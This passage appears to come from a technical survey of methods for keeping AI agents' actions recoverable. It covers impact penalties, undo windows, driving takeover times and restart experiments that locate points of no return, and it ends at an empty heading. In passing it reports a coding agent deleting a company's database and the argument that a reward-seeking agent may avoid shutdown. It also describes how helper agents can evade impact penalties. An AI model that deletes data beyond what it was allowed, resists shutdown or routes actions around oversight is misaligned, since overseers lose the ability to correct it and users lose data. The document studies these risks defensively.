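Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* why the penalty's weight is hard to set. A designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the useful range is narrow, one reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing harm.

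Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. Their method keeps the structure of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a cautious default. The agent takes the action with the highest value after the penalty. After each action, the weight changes as follows:

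$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the deployer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 5 per cent, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore makes the agent more cautious until 19 harmless ones have cancelled the increase.

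Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate solutions to each, and the most thorough one had a 50 per cent chance of containing a planted security flaw. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each candidate in ten reviews. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29 per cent of the problems and let through a flaw in 55 per cent. With a target flaw rate of 5 per cent, flaws got through in exactly 5 per cent of the problems, but the agent solved only 14.3 per cent. Always choosing the least thorough solution would have solved 12 per cent with no planted flaws. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, a target violation rate of 10 per cent gave an actual rate of 10.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without the penalty.

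The method controls a long-run average, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It learns from a harm only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the action was irreversible. Slow detection also weakens the guarantee. If overseers can learn of a harm up to 100 actions late, the upper limit on the harm rate over the first 1,000 actions rises by 10 percentage points. The scores also need not relate to recovery, so a deployer who wants the penalty to reflect recovery time would have to make one of the overseers estimate it.

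*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe the full state of the world. The agent compares what it expects each auxiliary goal to be worth before and after an action, given its beliefs. Nayebi also adds a separate term for keeping the off switch working and gives it more weight than the low-impact penalty or the task. He proves that, in a one-round game, an agent with suitable weights always waits for the human's decision and leaves the switch intact. The paper is purely theoretical. In the game, the switch either works or doesn't, and the time a person needs to use it isn't modeled, so the keyboard of Summer Yue's Mac mini would count as a working switch even though she had to run to it.

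*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative effects, so Turner and colleagues' argument about the off switch applies to it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places relative reachability in the same line of research as learned detectors of irreversible actions and guards that block a language-model agent's tool calls. Such guards inspect individual calls from outside the model, so they avoid the calculation of routes between all possible states that made Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure impractical beyond gridworlds.

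*Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) tested whether an agent that expects its instructions to change keeps its options open without a penalty. In its games, which have two or four locations, a robot helps a person whose goal moves. When the person acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. It rarely took any when the person acted optimally. The games are tiny, but the results don't support relying on an agent's uncertainty about future instructions to keep its actions reversible.

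### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline solves offsetting by taking everything before the latest action as given, so it misses delayed consequences. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the drop, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, the fall is already part of the baseline, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

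Turner and colleagues' off-switch gridworld shows how large the error can be. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and γ at 0.996. Disabling the switch makes the goal worth 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the goal is worth 249 and the penalty is only 1. If the penalty were measured against being switched off, it would be 250.

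The usual way to catch delayed effects is to simulate the future. An inaction rollout predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts only at nine steps in, which misses anything later. Krakovna and colleagues combine all future steps, giving less weight to distant ones. They treat doing nothing as having the same effect as being turned off for that step. An inaction rollout therefore also predicts what would happen if overseers halted the agent now, which they need to know before using a stop control.

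Penalties computed with rollouts don't reward an agent for reversing an action within its undo window. In one of Vika's examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop and is immediately penalized for everything that might happen if the door stays open. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, so closing it doesn't reduce that penalty. Similarly, an agent that schedules a deletion for 48 hours later is penalized when it schedules it. Cancelling the deletion within the window doesn't remove the penalty and may add another, because it changes what would otherwise happen.

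Vika proposes returning to the original inaction baseline, which rewards closing the door, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. An agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe has no reason to put it back on the belt. But Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning points after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being shut down. They also note that some tasks have no clear end state to reward, and they consider offsetting unsolved.

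### When doing nothing is unsafe

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, which is usually true for a cleaning robot. But an agent driving on a motorway will crash if it does nothing, as Lindner and colleagues point out, and an agent halfway through moving a database can also do damage by stopping. A penalty that compares the agent's actions with a crash is of little use. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where the agent could spill coffee without being penalized because the default outcome is already a crash.

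One response is that the baseline isn't meant to be good. In the comments on her post, Vika describes it as what happens by default, used to separate the agent's effects from everything else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes these baselines as reference points for measuring impact, not for judging performance. This answers the objection when the goal is to measure side effects, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to know whether halting the agent is safe.

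Designers can also choose a better default, such as staying in the lane, but someone then has to write one for each kind of task. Overman and Bayati tried four defaults in their software test, and the rate of flaws stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target with each. However, their guarantee assumes that the default causes no harm.

Even a safe default can be a poor comparison in a sensitive environment. If small actions have large and unpredictable effects, as they do on the weather, every action will look very different from inaction. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent then either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real damage. They favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific futures, so that random variation cancels out. In 2021, they knew of no working method that did this.

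### Helper agents

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can evade both penalties by creating a helper to do the work and restricting its own future actions, because the penalties depend on what the agent itself could do next. The objection applies to any measure based on only one agent's abilities.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* offers a partial reply. With inaction rollouts, creating the helper counts toward the penalty, because the forecast includes what the helper will do while its creator does nothing. After that, the stepwise baseline in effect becomes an ordinary inaction baseline. But the restriction also weakens, because it now limits what the helper actually does rather than what the agent is able to do. Nayebi instead requires that any agents the system creates also obey shutdown commands. He proves an upper limit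 on the probability of a violation if the system has learned each safety term accurately enough.

A time margin has the same weakness if it covers only the agent's own pending tool calls. When the agent hands a deletion to a scheduled job or to another agent, its list of pending calls may be empty even though the deletion is seconds away.

### What the overseer could restore

The maximum in the reachability formula runs over the agent's own policies, and attainable utility measures the goals that the agent could pursue. The time margin depends instead on what someone else could restore, and by what deadline. Reachability can therefore be low when others have time to restore the earlier state, or high when they don't. The coding agent at PocketOS couldn't restore the database it had deleted, so its reachability for the earlier state was zero, but Railway restored the data within about three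 days. Conversely, an agent might encrypt a folder and hold the only key in its working memory. It could decrypt the folder in two steps, which gives a reachability of 0.81, but if an overseer shuts the agent down and the key is lost, nobody can restore the folder.

*Be Considerate* (2021) discusses including another agent's expected reward in the calculation, which can prevent some harm to that agent. A designer could treat the overseer as the other agent. But a measure of what the overseer could achieve by acting perfectly from now on would still leave out the time she needs to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

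Discounting also handles deadlines poorly, because it lowers reachability a little with each step, while an undo window closes all at once. If the window lasts 48 hours, a repair that takes 47 hours succeeds and one that takes 49 fails, yet their discounted values would be almost the same. Engineers of automated cars use a form of reachability with a fixed time limit, which suits this problem better.

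*From Emergence to Reversibility* comes closer to a measure that an overseer could use. It formally tests whether a group of agents is still reversible, counting only interventions that a supervisor can make within a declared response budget. An intervention passes if it keeps the worst-case probability of the prohibited effect below a set limit while preserving more than a minimum amount of useful work. In the paper's logistics example, the prohibited effect is a delivery that still enters a closed region, and the useful work is delivery everywhere else.

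The test gives a yes or no answer for a single moment, but it can also be used to find the time margin. If the response budget covers all the time required, the margin is the time until no intervention passes the test. Calculating it requires a complete list of the available interventions, including those that only other companies can carry out. At PocketOS, a list of Crane's own options would have contained nothing that worked, because only Railway could reach the surviving copy.

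## How automated driving calculates the last moment to react

A car approaching an obstacle reaches a point after which neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash. Engineers of automated cars can calculate this deadline continually as the car moves. Psychologists and engineers have also measured how long people need to take back the controls, so driving research covers both parts of the time margin, the time available and the time needed.

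### Time to collision and time to react

Time to collision is the time until impact if the car and everything around it keep their current speed and direction. For an object directly ahead, time to collision equals the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that is 60 metres from a stopped obstacle has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

The driver must act well before that. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so braking must begin within the next 35 metres, which the car covers in 1.75 seconds. For a stationary obstacle at distance D, a car with speed v and braking power a must start braking within

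$$t_{\text{brake}} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to get the brakes working has a margin of minus 0.75 seconds.

The 1.75 seconds already allow for braking. The car takes 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, but braking makes the deadline only 1.25 seconds earlier, because the car would cover those 25 metres in 1.25 seconds at full speed. An engineer could also count 3 seconds as the time available and include 1.25 seconds for braking in the time required, which gives the same margin.

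Braking too late to avoid a collision still makes it less severe. The driver in the example starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 15.5 m/s instead of 20, with 40 per cent less kinetic energy.

Time to collision can hide large differences in urgency. A car travelling at 40 m/s, 120 metres from an obstacle, has 3 seconds to collision but must brake within half a second. Zu, Cai and Li (2026), in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, warn that situations with the same time to collision can demand very different braking. Even so, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, finds that time to collision is the most common trigger for evasive steering.

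*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives each manoeuvre, typically braking, steering and accelerating, its own deadline, which is the latest moment the driver can start it and still avoid the collision. Time to react is the latest of these deadlines. Suppose the next lane is free and the car in the example can clear the obstacle by moving 2 metres sideways, also at 8 m/s². That takes 0.7 seconds, so the driver can wait 2.3 seconds before steering. The margin improves to minus 0.2 seconds, so the driver still reacts too late.

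The deadline changes as the car and its surroundings move, so *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated cars, recalculates a "last safe intervention time" at every time step. It simulates switching from the planned path to an emergency manoeuvre after different delays, and finds the longest delay that keeps the predicted risk below a threshold. The car uses the result as a measure of urgency.

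### Bounding the deadline with reachable sets

Testing a handful of manoeuvres can't prove that a collision is unavoidable, because an untested manoeuvre might avoid it. In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff therefore consider every possible manoeuvre at once. A reachable set contains all the positions and velocities that a car could have at a given moment without having hit anything. Like the reachability penalties for side effects, it describes which states remain attainable, but only within a fixed time limit. If the set is empty at the end of the planning horizon (3 seconds in their examples), no manoeuvre avoids a collision.

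Time to react can then be written as

$$\text{TTR} = \sup\bigl\{t^* - t_0 : \text{no collision up to } t^*,\ R(t_f;\, x(t^*), t^*) \neq \emptyset \bigr\}$$

Here t₀ is the present time, x(t\*) is the state the car will be in at time t\* if it keeps its course, and R is the set of states it could still reach from there by the time horizon, t_f. The formula gives the latest point on the current course from which the car can still escape.

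The algorithm builds the set in steps of 0.1 seconds. At each step it adds every state the car could move to and removes those that overlap an obstacle. It then repeats the calculation from different points along the course, trying a later point if it finds an escape and an earlier one if it doesn't. This search works because if the car has no escape from one point, it has none from any later point on the same course.

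Calculating the exact set usually takes too long, so Söntges and colleagues compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. They model the car as a disc that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² along the road and across it, which makes it more agile than a real car. If the disc can't escape, neither can the car. Söntges and Althoff explain in *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* that the reverse doesn't follow, because the disc may have an escape that a real car couldn't drive. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the time to react.

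To see how close the bound was, Söntges and colleagues also searched for the latest escape they could construct for the same simplified car.

| Simulated scene | Speed | Latest escape found | No escape from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road with a stationary obstacle | 20 m/s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Left turn at an intersection | 7 m/s | 1.0 s | 1.1 s |
| T-junction with three other vehicles | 14 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |

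With time steps of 0.01 seconds, the gap in the first scene narrowed to between 0.72 and 0.79 seconds.

Which bound to use depends on the decision. A system that overrides the driver to soften an unavoidable crash should use the upper bound, so that it never takes over while the driver could still escape. Anyone judging whether the driver has enough time should use the lower bound. At the T-junction, a driver who needed 0.4 seconds would have 0.1 seconds to spare by the upper bound but would be 0.1 seconds too late by the lower.

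The calculation also takes time. Söntges and Althoff's first version needed several seconds to look 3 seconds ahead. In the later paper, checking a point close to the deadline took less than 100 milliseconds. But a full search needs several checks, and those further from the deadline take longer because more escapes remain. Söntges and colleagues suggest starting each search from the previous answer.

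Both bounds depend on predicting what other road users will do. The simulations assume that other drivers obey traffic rules and have limited speed and acceleration. At the T-junction, the prediction covers every turn the other vehicles might make, which leaves few escapes. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists dependence on accurate predictions among the method's remaining problems, along with memory and computing time. The bounds also depend on the horizon, since an escape counts as successful even if it leads to a crash in the fourth second.

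### Responding and understanding

A conditionally automated car drives itself but may issue a request for the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Until then, the driver may be reading or watching a film. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, which found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. As with nuclear plant crews, some drivers take far longer than the average.

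A driver can respond quickly without understanding the situation. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is take-over time all that matters?*, tested 79 people in a driving simulator. Some wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video while the car drove itself, and a control group had no other task. The distracted drivers returned their hands to the wheel as fast as the control group and took at most slightly longer to intervene. But those who had been reading or watching a video strayed an average of 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Zeeb and colleagues conclude that drivers get ready to steer almost by reflex, but that distraction impairs their understanding of the situation. The situations weren't critical, and a few centimetres rarely matter on an open road, so the study doesn't show how much distraction adds to the risk of a crash.

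Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed the stages separately in a simulator study with 60 people. The most distracting task was Tetris on a tablet, which they chose because it is hard to put down. After a highly distracting drive, 90 per cent of drivers had reached each stage within the following times:

| Stage | Time after the request |
|---|---|
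| Eyes on the road | 3–4 s |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s |

Drivers can therefore be in control for several seconds before they have checked what is beside them or how fast they are going. At the study's speed of 120 km/h, the car covers 400 to 500 metres in 12 to 15 seconds. A glance at a mirror is only a rough sign of understanding, since a driver may look without taking anything in. Unlike Zeeb and colleagues, Kuehn and colleagues found that distraction also slowed drivers' physical responses, perhaps because the game kept their hands busy.

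Drivers take even longer to steady their driving. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined data from two simulator experiments and found that speed and weaving settled 8 to 10 seconds after the takeover. The cars in the studies they reviewed gave an average of 6 seconds' warning, so many drivers would reach the hazard before their driving had settled. Heart rate and skin conductance took longer to recover. In three earlier experiments they describe, drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds to report feeling fully in control.

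In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that a car should allow the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Across studies that recommended a total, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. Designers choose the buffer in advance, partly to cover errors in the prediction, and nobody measured it as a recovery time. The software vendor TinyFish nonetheless describes it as the time a person needs after responding before outcomes become acceptable.

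People also tend to take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers with 3 seconds to take over did so in 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers with 11 seconds took 3.47 seconds. Very short deadlines tend to produce overreactions and worse driving, but very early requests can seem like false alarms. The NRC's formula for the chance of missing a deadline, given earlier, treats time required and time available as independent. If the response times used in it were measured without time pressure, it could therefore overstate how often people respond too late and leave out the mistakes they make when they rush.

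Zu and colleagues' system divides the distance left before a safety limit by the car's speed, then compares that time with how long the driver needs to react, take control and stabilise the car. If the driver needs more time than is left, the car issues a more urgent warning and starts braking or steadying itself. They tested the system only in simulation, where it gave 1.84 seconds of warning, compared with 0.86 for a system based on time to collision. Even the longer warning is shorter than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so the car would often have to act before the driver could take over.

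Drivers may get no request to take over. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two cars with driver assistance on a track, driving them around sharp curves and towards stationary obstacles. These cars require constant supervision, unlike conditionally automated ones. Neither car asked the driver to take over in any test, although they gave other warnings in some. The two test drivers knew what was coming, but an ordinary driver might not have noticed the danger in time.

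### What carries over to software agents

The distinction between time to collision and time to react also applies to agents. If an agent's deletion becomes permanent in six hours and restoring the data takes four, someone must start within two. An overseer may have several ways to intervene, each with its own deadline. The one with the latest deadline isn't always the best choice, because the overseer may need to understand more before using it. A driver can brake without checking the next lane but needs to check it before swerving. Similarly, an overseer needs to understand less to cut an agent's network access than to choose which of its changes to reverse. The overseer should therefore compare how much time each option leaves after subtracting the time needed to understand enough to use it.

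The difference between responding and understanding probably also applies to overseeing AI agents. TinyFish likens clicking "approve" to putting one's hands on the wheel. The number of seconds drivers need doesn't apply, because a driver is already in the car, while the person responsible for an agent may be asleep. A deployer would have to time its own reviewers and record both when they understood the problem and when they clicked.

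The proof that no escape exists is much harder to apply to AI agents. It works for cars because physics limits their acceleration, whatever the driver tries. Tool calls have no such limit, as the PocketOS deletion showed, and the list of known recoveries may be incomplete, as it was in that case. An overseer who finds no way to undo an action has usually shown only that the known methods fail.

Cars also move continuously. If a car keeps its course towards a stationary obstacle, its time to react falls by a tenth of a second every tenth of a second, so frequent recalculation misses little. But a single call by an agent, such as one that empties a trash folder, can cut the recovery time from days to zero. Recalculating the deadline only after each call would catch this too late, so a monitor has to estimate each call's effect before it runs.

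The deadline is easier to calculate for AI agents than for cars when a service documents a fixed undo window and applies it reliably. A program can then work out the deadline from the time of the action, without predicting anyone's behaviour. Railway's 48-hour delay is an example, provided that the program knows which deletions the delay covers.

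## Finding the point of no return by trying to recover

Engineers can prove that a car has no escape left, but nobody has an equivalent proof for an AI agent's mistakes. Researchers can instead test whether recovery is still possible by saving the state of a test environment after every step, returning to a chosen step, and counting how often attempts to recover from there succeed. If recovery succeeds from step 20 but fails every time from step 21, step 21 is the point of no return, at least for that recovery method. These trials are expensive, and earlier researchers avoided them by training detectors to recognise irreversible actions from past runs.

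### Learned detectors

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a detector using only the order of events. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball falling from a table. The glass shatters, so in a record of many falls it is always on the table before it is on the floor. The ball bounces back up, so each position comes first about half the time.

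The method takes pairs of observations from an agent's past runs, no more than a set number of steps apart. It shuffles each pair and trains a neural network to predict which observation came first, so nobody has to label any actions. If the network's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, the method treats the move from the earlier state to the later one as irreversible.

The order in which states occur is only a proxy for reversibility, but Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that it puts an upper limit on how likely the agent is to return to an earlier state. For each action, the method estimates how often the old state comes after the new one when both occur in a run. The true value of this figure is at least half the probability that the agent returns to the old state. If the true value is 0.05, the agent returns at most 10 per cent of the time, but a high value does not guarantee that the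 agent is likely to return.

An agent can use the detector in two ways. The milder way is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it makes an irreversible move. Grinsztajn and colleagues tested this on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Only about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible, and some reversible ones are hard to recognise, such as a push that takes 17 moves to reverse. The agent with the penalty solved nearly every level. Ferret estimates that about half the levels can't be solved without an irreversible push, so the penalty didn't stop the agent from making one when it had to.

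The stricter version rejects any action that the detector rates as too hard to reverse and makes the agent choose again. With this filter, an agent that chose its actions at random reached the 50,000-step limit of a pole-balancing task. Two standard learning agents without the filter lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The detector had learned from random runs that averaged 20 steps.

The main weakness is that the order of events also depends on the agent's habits. If an agent always visits one state before another, the network learns that order even when going back is easy. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this problem by using agents that are still learning and act partly at random. If an office agent archived thousands of emails and never moved one back, its data would wrongly make archiving look irreversible.

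A detector that relies on order also can't distinguish a permanent loss from a harmless pause when each observation is identical to the last. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, give the example of an object that has fallen out of a robot's reach. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the limit on the distance between paired observations makes the detector miss returns that take longer, and that a single threshold works poorly in some environments.

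Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use human labels instead. They assume that once an agent enters an irreversible state, every later state in the run is irreversible too. A person can then find the first such state by binary search, checking the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 100 steps needs about seven checks. In a maze task, an average of 3,260 labels covered all 200,000 states the agent visited.

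A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the agent asks a person for a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. In simulated tasks where a robot arm handled objects, agents needed about 100 resets in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. The method still needs thousands of labels, and classifier errors can delay a request for help.

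"Irreversible" here means the agent can't recover alone. When the arm drops a mug out of reach, a person can put it back, so the state is reversible for an overseer. The method also relies on that person to know which states are irreversible, and even an expert may not know this for a software agent halfway through a long task.

### Restarting a coding agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, find out by experiment. They take a failed run, return the agent to an intermediate step and let it continue many times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates what they call the prefix value:

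$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left})$$

Here h is the history of the run up to step t, and B is the total number of steps allowed, which was 100. The continuations differ because the language model chooses its actions partly at random.

The agent ran on an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tried to fix reported bugs in real software projects. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68 per cent of the attempts. Shen and colleagues chose failed runs from the 21 tasks in which it had succeeded between two and six times. They left out tasks that the agent almost never solved because a run on such a task has little chance of success to lose.

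To recreate an intermediate state, the researchers started a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and reran the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, and they discarded the run if anything differed. Only 70 of 94 runs passed this check. Most of the others printed something that changed each time, such as a random token. After replacing some of the discarded runs, they had 47 failed runs to study.

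They first restarted the agent eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. Where the success rate dropped sharply between two of these points, they tested the steps in between. A state qualified as a point of no return if at least 24 restarts from it had all failed, which put the statistical upper limit on the chance of success below 15 per cent. The procedure took 15,576 restarts, or about 331 per run, and produced a certified point of no return for each of the 47 runs.

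In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from step 5. At step 6 it searched for a file because it had wrongly decided that another part of the code was responsible, and none of the 32 restarts after that step succeeded. The search changed nothing, but the agent never recovered from the misdiagnosis that led to it.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop like this accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the chance of success declined over several steps. The largest drop typically came 28 per cent of the way through the run, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later.

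The number of steps left affects these results, because a restart from step 80 gives the agent only 20 steps to finish. About 31 per cent of all restarts ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage on ten runs with the full 100 steps after each restart, the largest drop came later in four of them. A point of no return may therefore only mean that the agent had too few steps left to finish. The problem was worse for a second, weaker agent, which ran out of steps in 58 per cent of its restarts.

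### Where judges put the mistake

Developers often look for the cause of a failure by asking a person or a language model to mark the first mistake in the transcript. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four language models, which marked a first mistake in 162 cases and reported none in 26. Of the 162 marked steps, 43 came after the certified point of no return. The table also includes labels for 30 of the runs from a person and a fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5.

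| Judge | Labels | At the largest drop | After the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 1 | 11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| Human annotator | 23 | 2 | 10 |

The Matplotlib run had been unrecoverable since step 6, but three of the four main judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth chose step 49, a test that passed.

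The judges also disagreed with one another. No two of the four main judges agreed on more than 21 of 57 transcripts, except the two GPT-6 models, which nearly always gave the same answer. Ten of the transcripts were of successful runs, and each GPT-6 model found a mistake in eight of those.

The small number of labels at the largest drop is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because Shen and colleagues' own procedure found that exact step only 28 per cent of the time in simulations based on the measured curves. The researchers also tested the labelled steps directly by restarting the agent at least 16 times from just before and just after each one. The success rate did not fall at 64 of the 95 distinct steps. But the judges were looking for the earliest error, and an early error may be a real mistake without affecting the outcome if the agent could still correct it.

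Labels placed after the point of no return are a more serious problem, because a deployer who treated the labelled step as the deadline for intervening would overestimate how long overseers had. The human annotator did no better than the models in this respect, placing 10 of 23 labels too late.

### A robot restarted four times per probe

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, use restarts to judge whether an alarm comes early enough. A simulated robot arm carries out household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove, with a limit of 520 steps. A program reads the internal activity of the model that controls the robot and estimates the probability of failure. Earlier studies measured the time from such an alarm to the end of the run. Rogers and colleagues measure the time from the alarm to the point of no return, which is closer to the time available to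 intervene.

Researchers restored saved simulator states at 838 points in 51 failed runs and let the robot continue four times from each point. They defined the point of no return as the first tested point where the estimated chance of success is at or below 10 per cent and remains so at every later tested point. With four restarts, the lowest success rate above zero is 25 per cent, so all four must fail at that point and at every later one.

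| Alarm threshold | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 190 steps | 64% |
| 0.7 | 55% | 160 steps | 25% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 70 steps | 14% |

The median covers only the failures that the alarm caught in time. At the strictest threshold, two-thirds of failures had passed the point of no return without an alarm.

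Rogers and colleagues say their estimates are too coarse to give precise failure times. The robot normally takes its most probable action, but they had to add randomness to make the restarts differ, and this changed what the robot could recover from. In one run the robot was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but some random continuations shook it free, which made the measured point of no return too late. In other situations the randomness made the robot drop things. Restarts also rarely succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, whatever state the robot was in.

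### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose each attempt at recovery has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p) to the power n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If p were any higher, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in 20.

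| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After four failures, recovery could still be more likely than not. A state with a 25 per cent chance of recovery would produce four failures in a row about 32 per cent of the time. Rogers and colleagues also require failures at every later probe, which filters out some of these false results. But the later probes start from later states, and the robot may have become unable to recover in between.

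With 24 failures, the upper bound on the chance of success is 12 per cent. Shen and colleagues use an approximation, the Wilson interval, which gives 10 per cent. Both are below their 15 per cent limit, but neither shows that success is impossible.

For example, the procedure certified two of the paper's own runs as lost at step 0, before the agent had done anything, even though two of the eight original attempts at each task had succeeded from the same starting point. In a later check, eight more attempts at each task all failed, so the chance of success was probably low, but it was not zero. These two runs account for only 4 of the 43 labels that came after the point of no return, so they hardly change the result about judges.

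The 95 per cent confidence applies to a single state chosen in advance, but Shen and colleagues' procedure may test several states in a run and reports the earliest one that passes. Testing several states creates more than one chance for a recoverable state to look unrecoverable through bad luck.

For an overseer, the more dangerous error is to treat a lost state as recoverable. The same formula covers this case with successes and failures swapped. If 24 recovery attempts all succeed, the chance of success is at least 88 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence level that a recovery procedure works at least 99 per cent of the time, a deployer would need 299 consecutive successes.

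### From finishing the task to undoing the harm

Both restart studies measure whether the agent can still finish its task. An overseer needs to know whether someone can still undo a harm, and one can be possible when the other is not. In 35 of Shen and colleagues' 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. Usually the agent had only been reading files, so there was nothing to undo. Although all 47 runs passed a point of no return, none did lasting damage, because even after a bad edit the researchers could delete the container and start again.

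An agent can also finish its task without undoing the harm. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested recovery from mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, personal apps and other software. In the personal apps, agents completed the task in 84 continuations, but the original error remained in 40 of them. In some of those 40, the user had still paid twice.

Dokme and colleagues therefore score whether an agent corrects the error separately from whether it completes the task. They saved the state just after each of 129 errors and tried to determine whether the error could be corrected before testing any agent on it. For 57 errors, they found a sequence of permitted actions that corrected the error and confirmed it by running it. For 15, they showed from the environment's code that no available operation could produce the correct state. They labelled the other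 57 unknown.

They then let 12 models continue from the saved states, with help ranging from none to a repair plan. The best model fully recovered in only 16 per cent of cases without help and 27 per cent with a plan. Full recovery also required the model to finish the task and, where there was a simulated user, to admit the error.

For 12 of the 57 errors with a known fix, no model made the correction at any level of help, despite at least 40 attempts per error. Anyone judging only by these failures would have concluded that the errors were almost certainly irreversible. The upper bound therefore applies only to whoever made the attempts and the methods they used.

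For some runs, Dokme and colleagues also looked for the exact action that made correction impossible. They required a working fix just before the action and proof that no fix was possible just after it. Whenever they could identify this action, it was the mistake itself. In those cases there was no undo window, and overseers could only have prevented the harm by stopping the action before it ran.

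### Running the recovery procedure from each saved state

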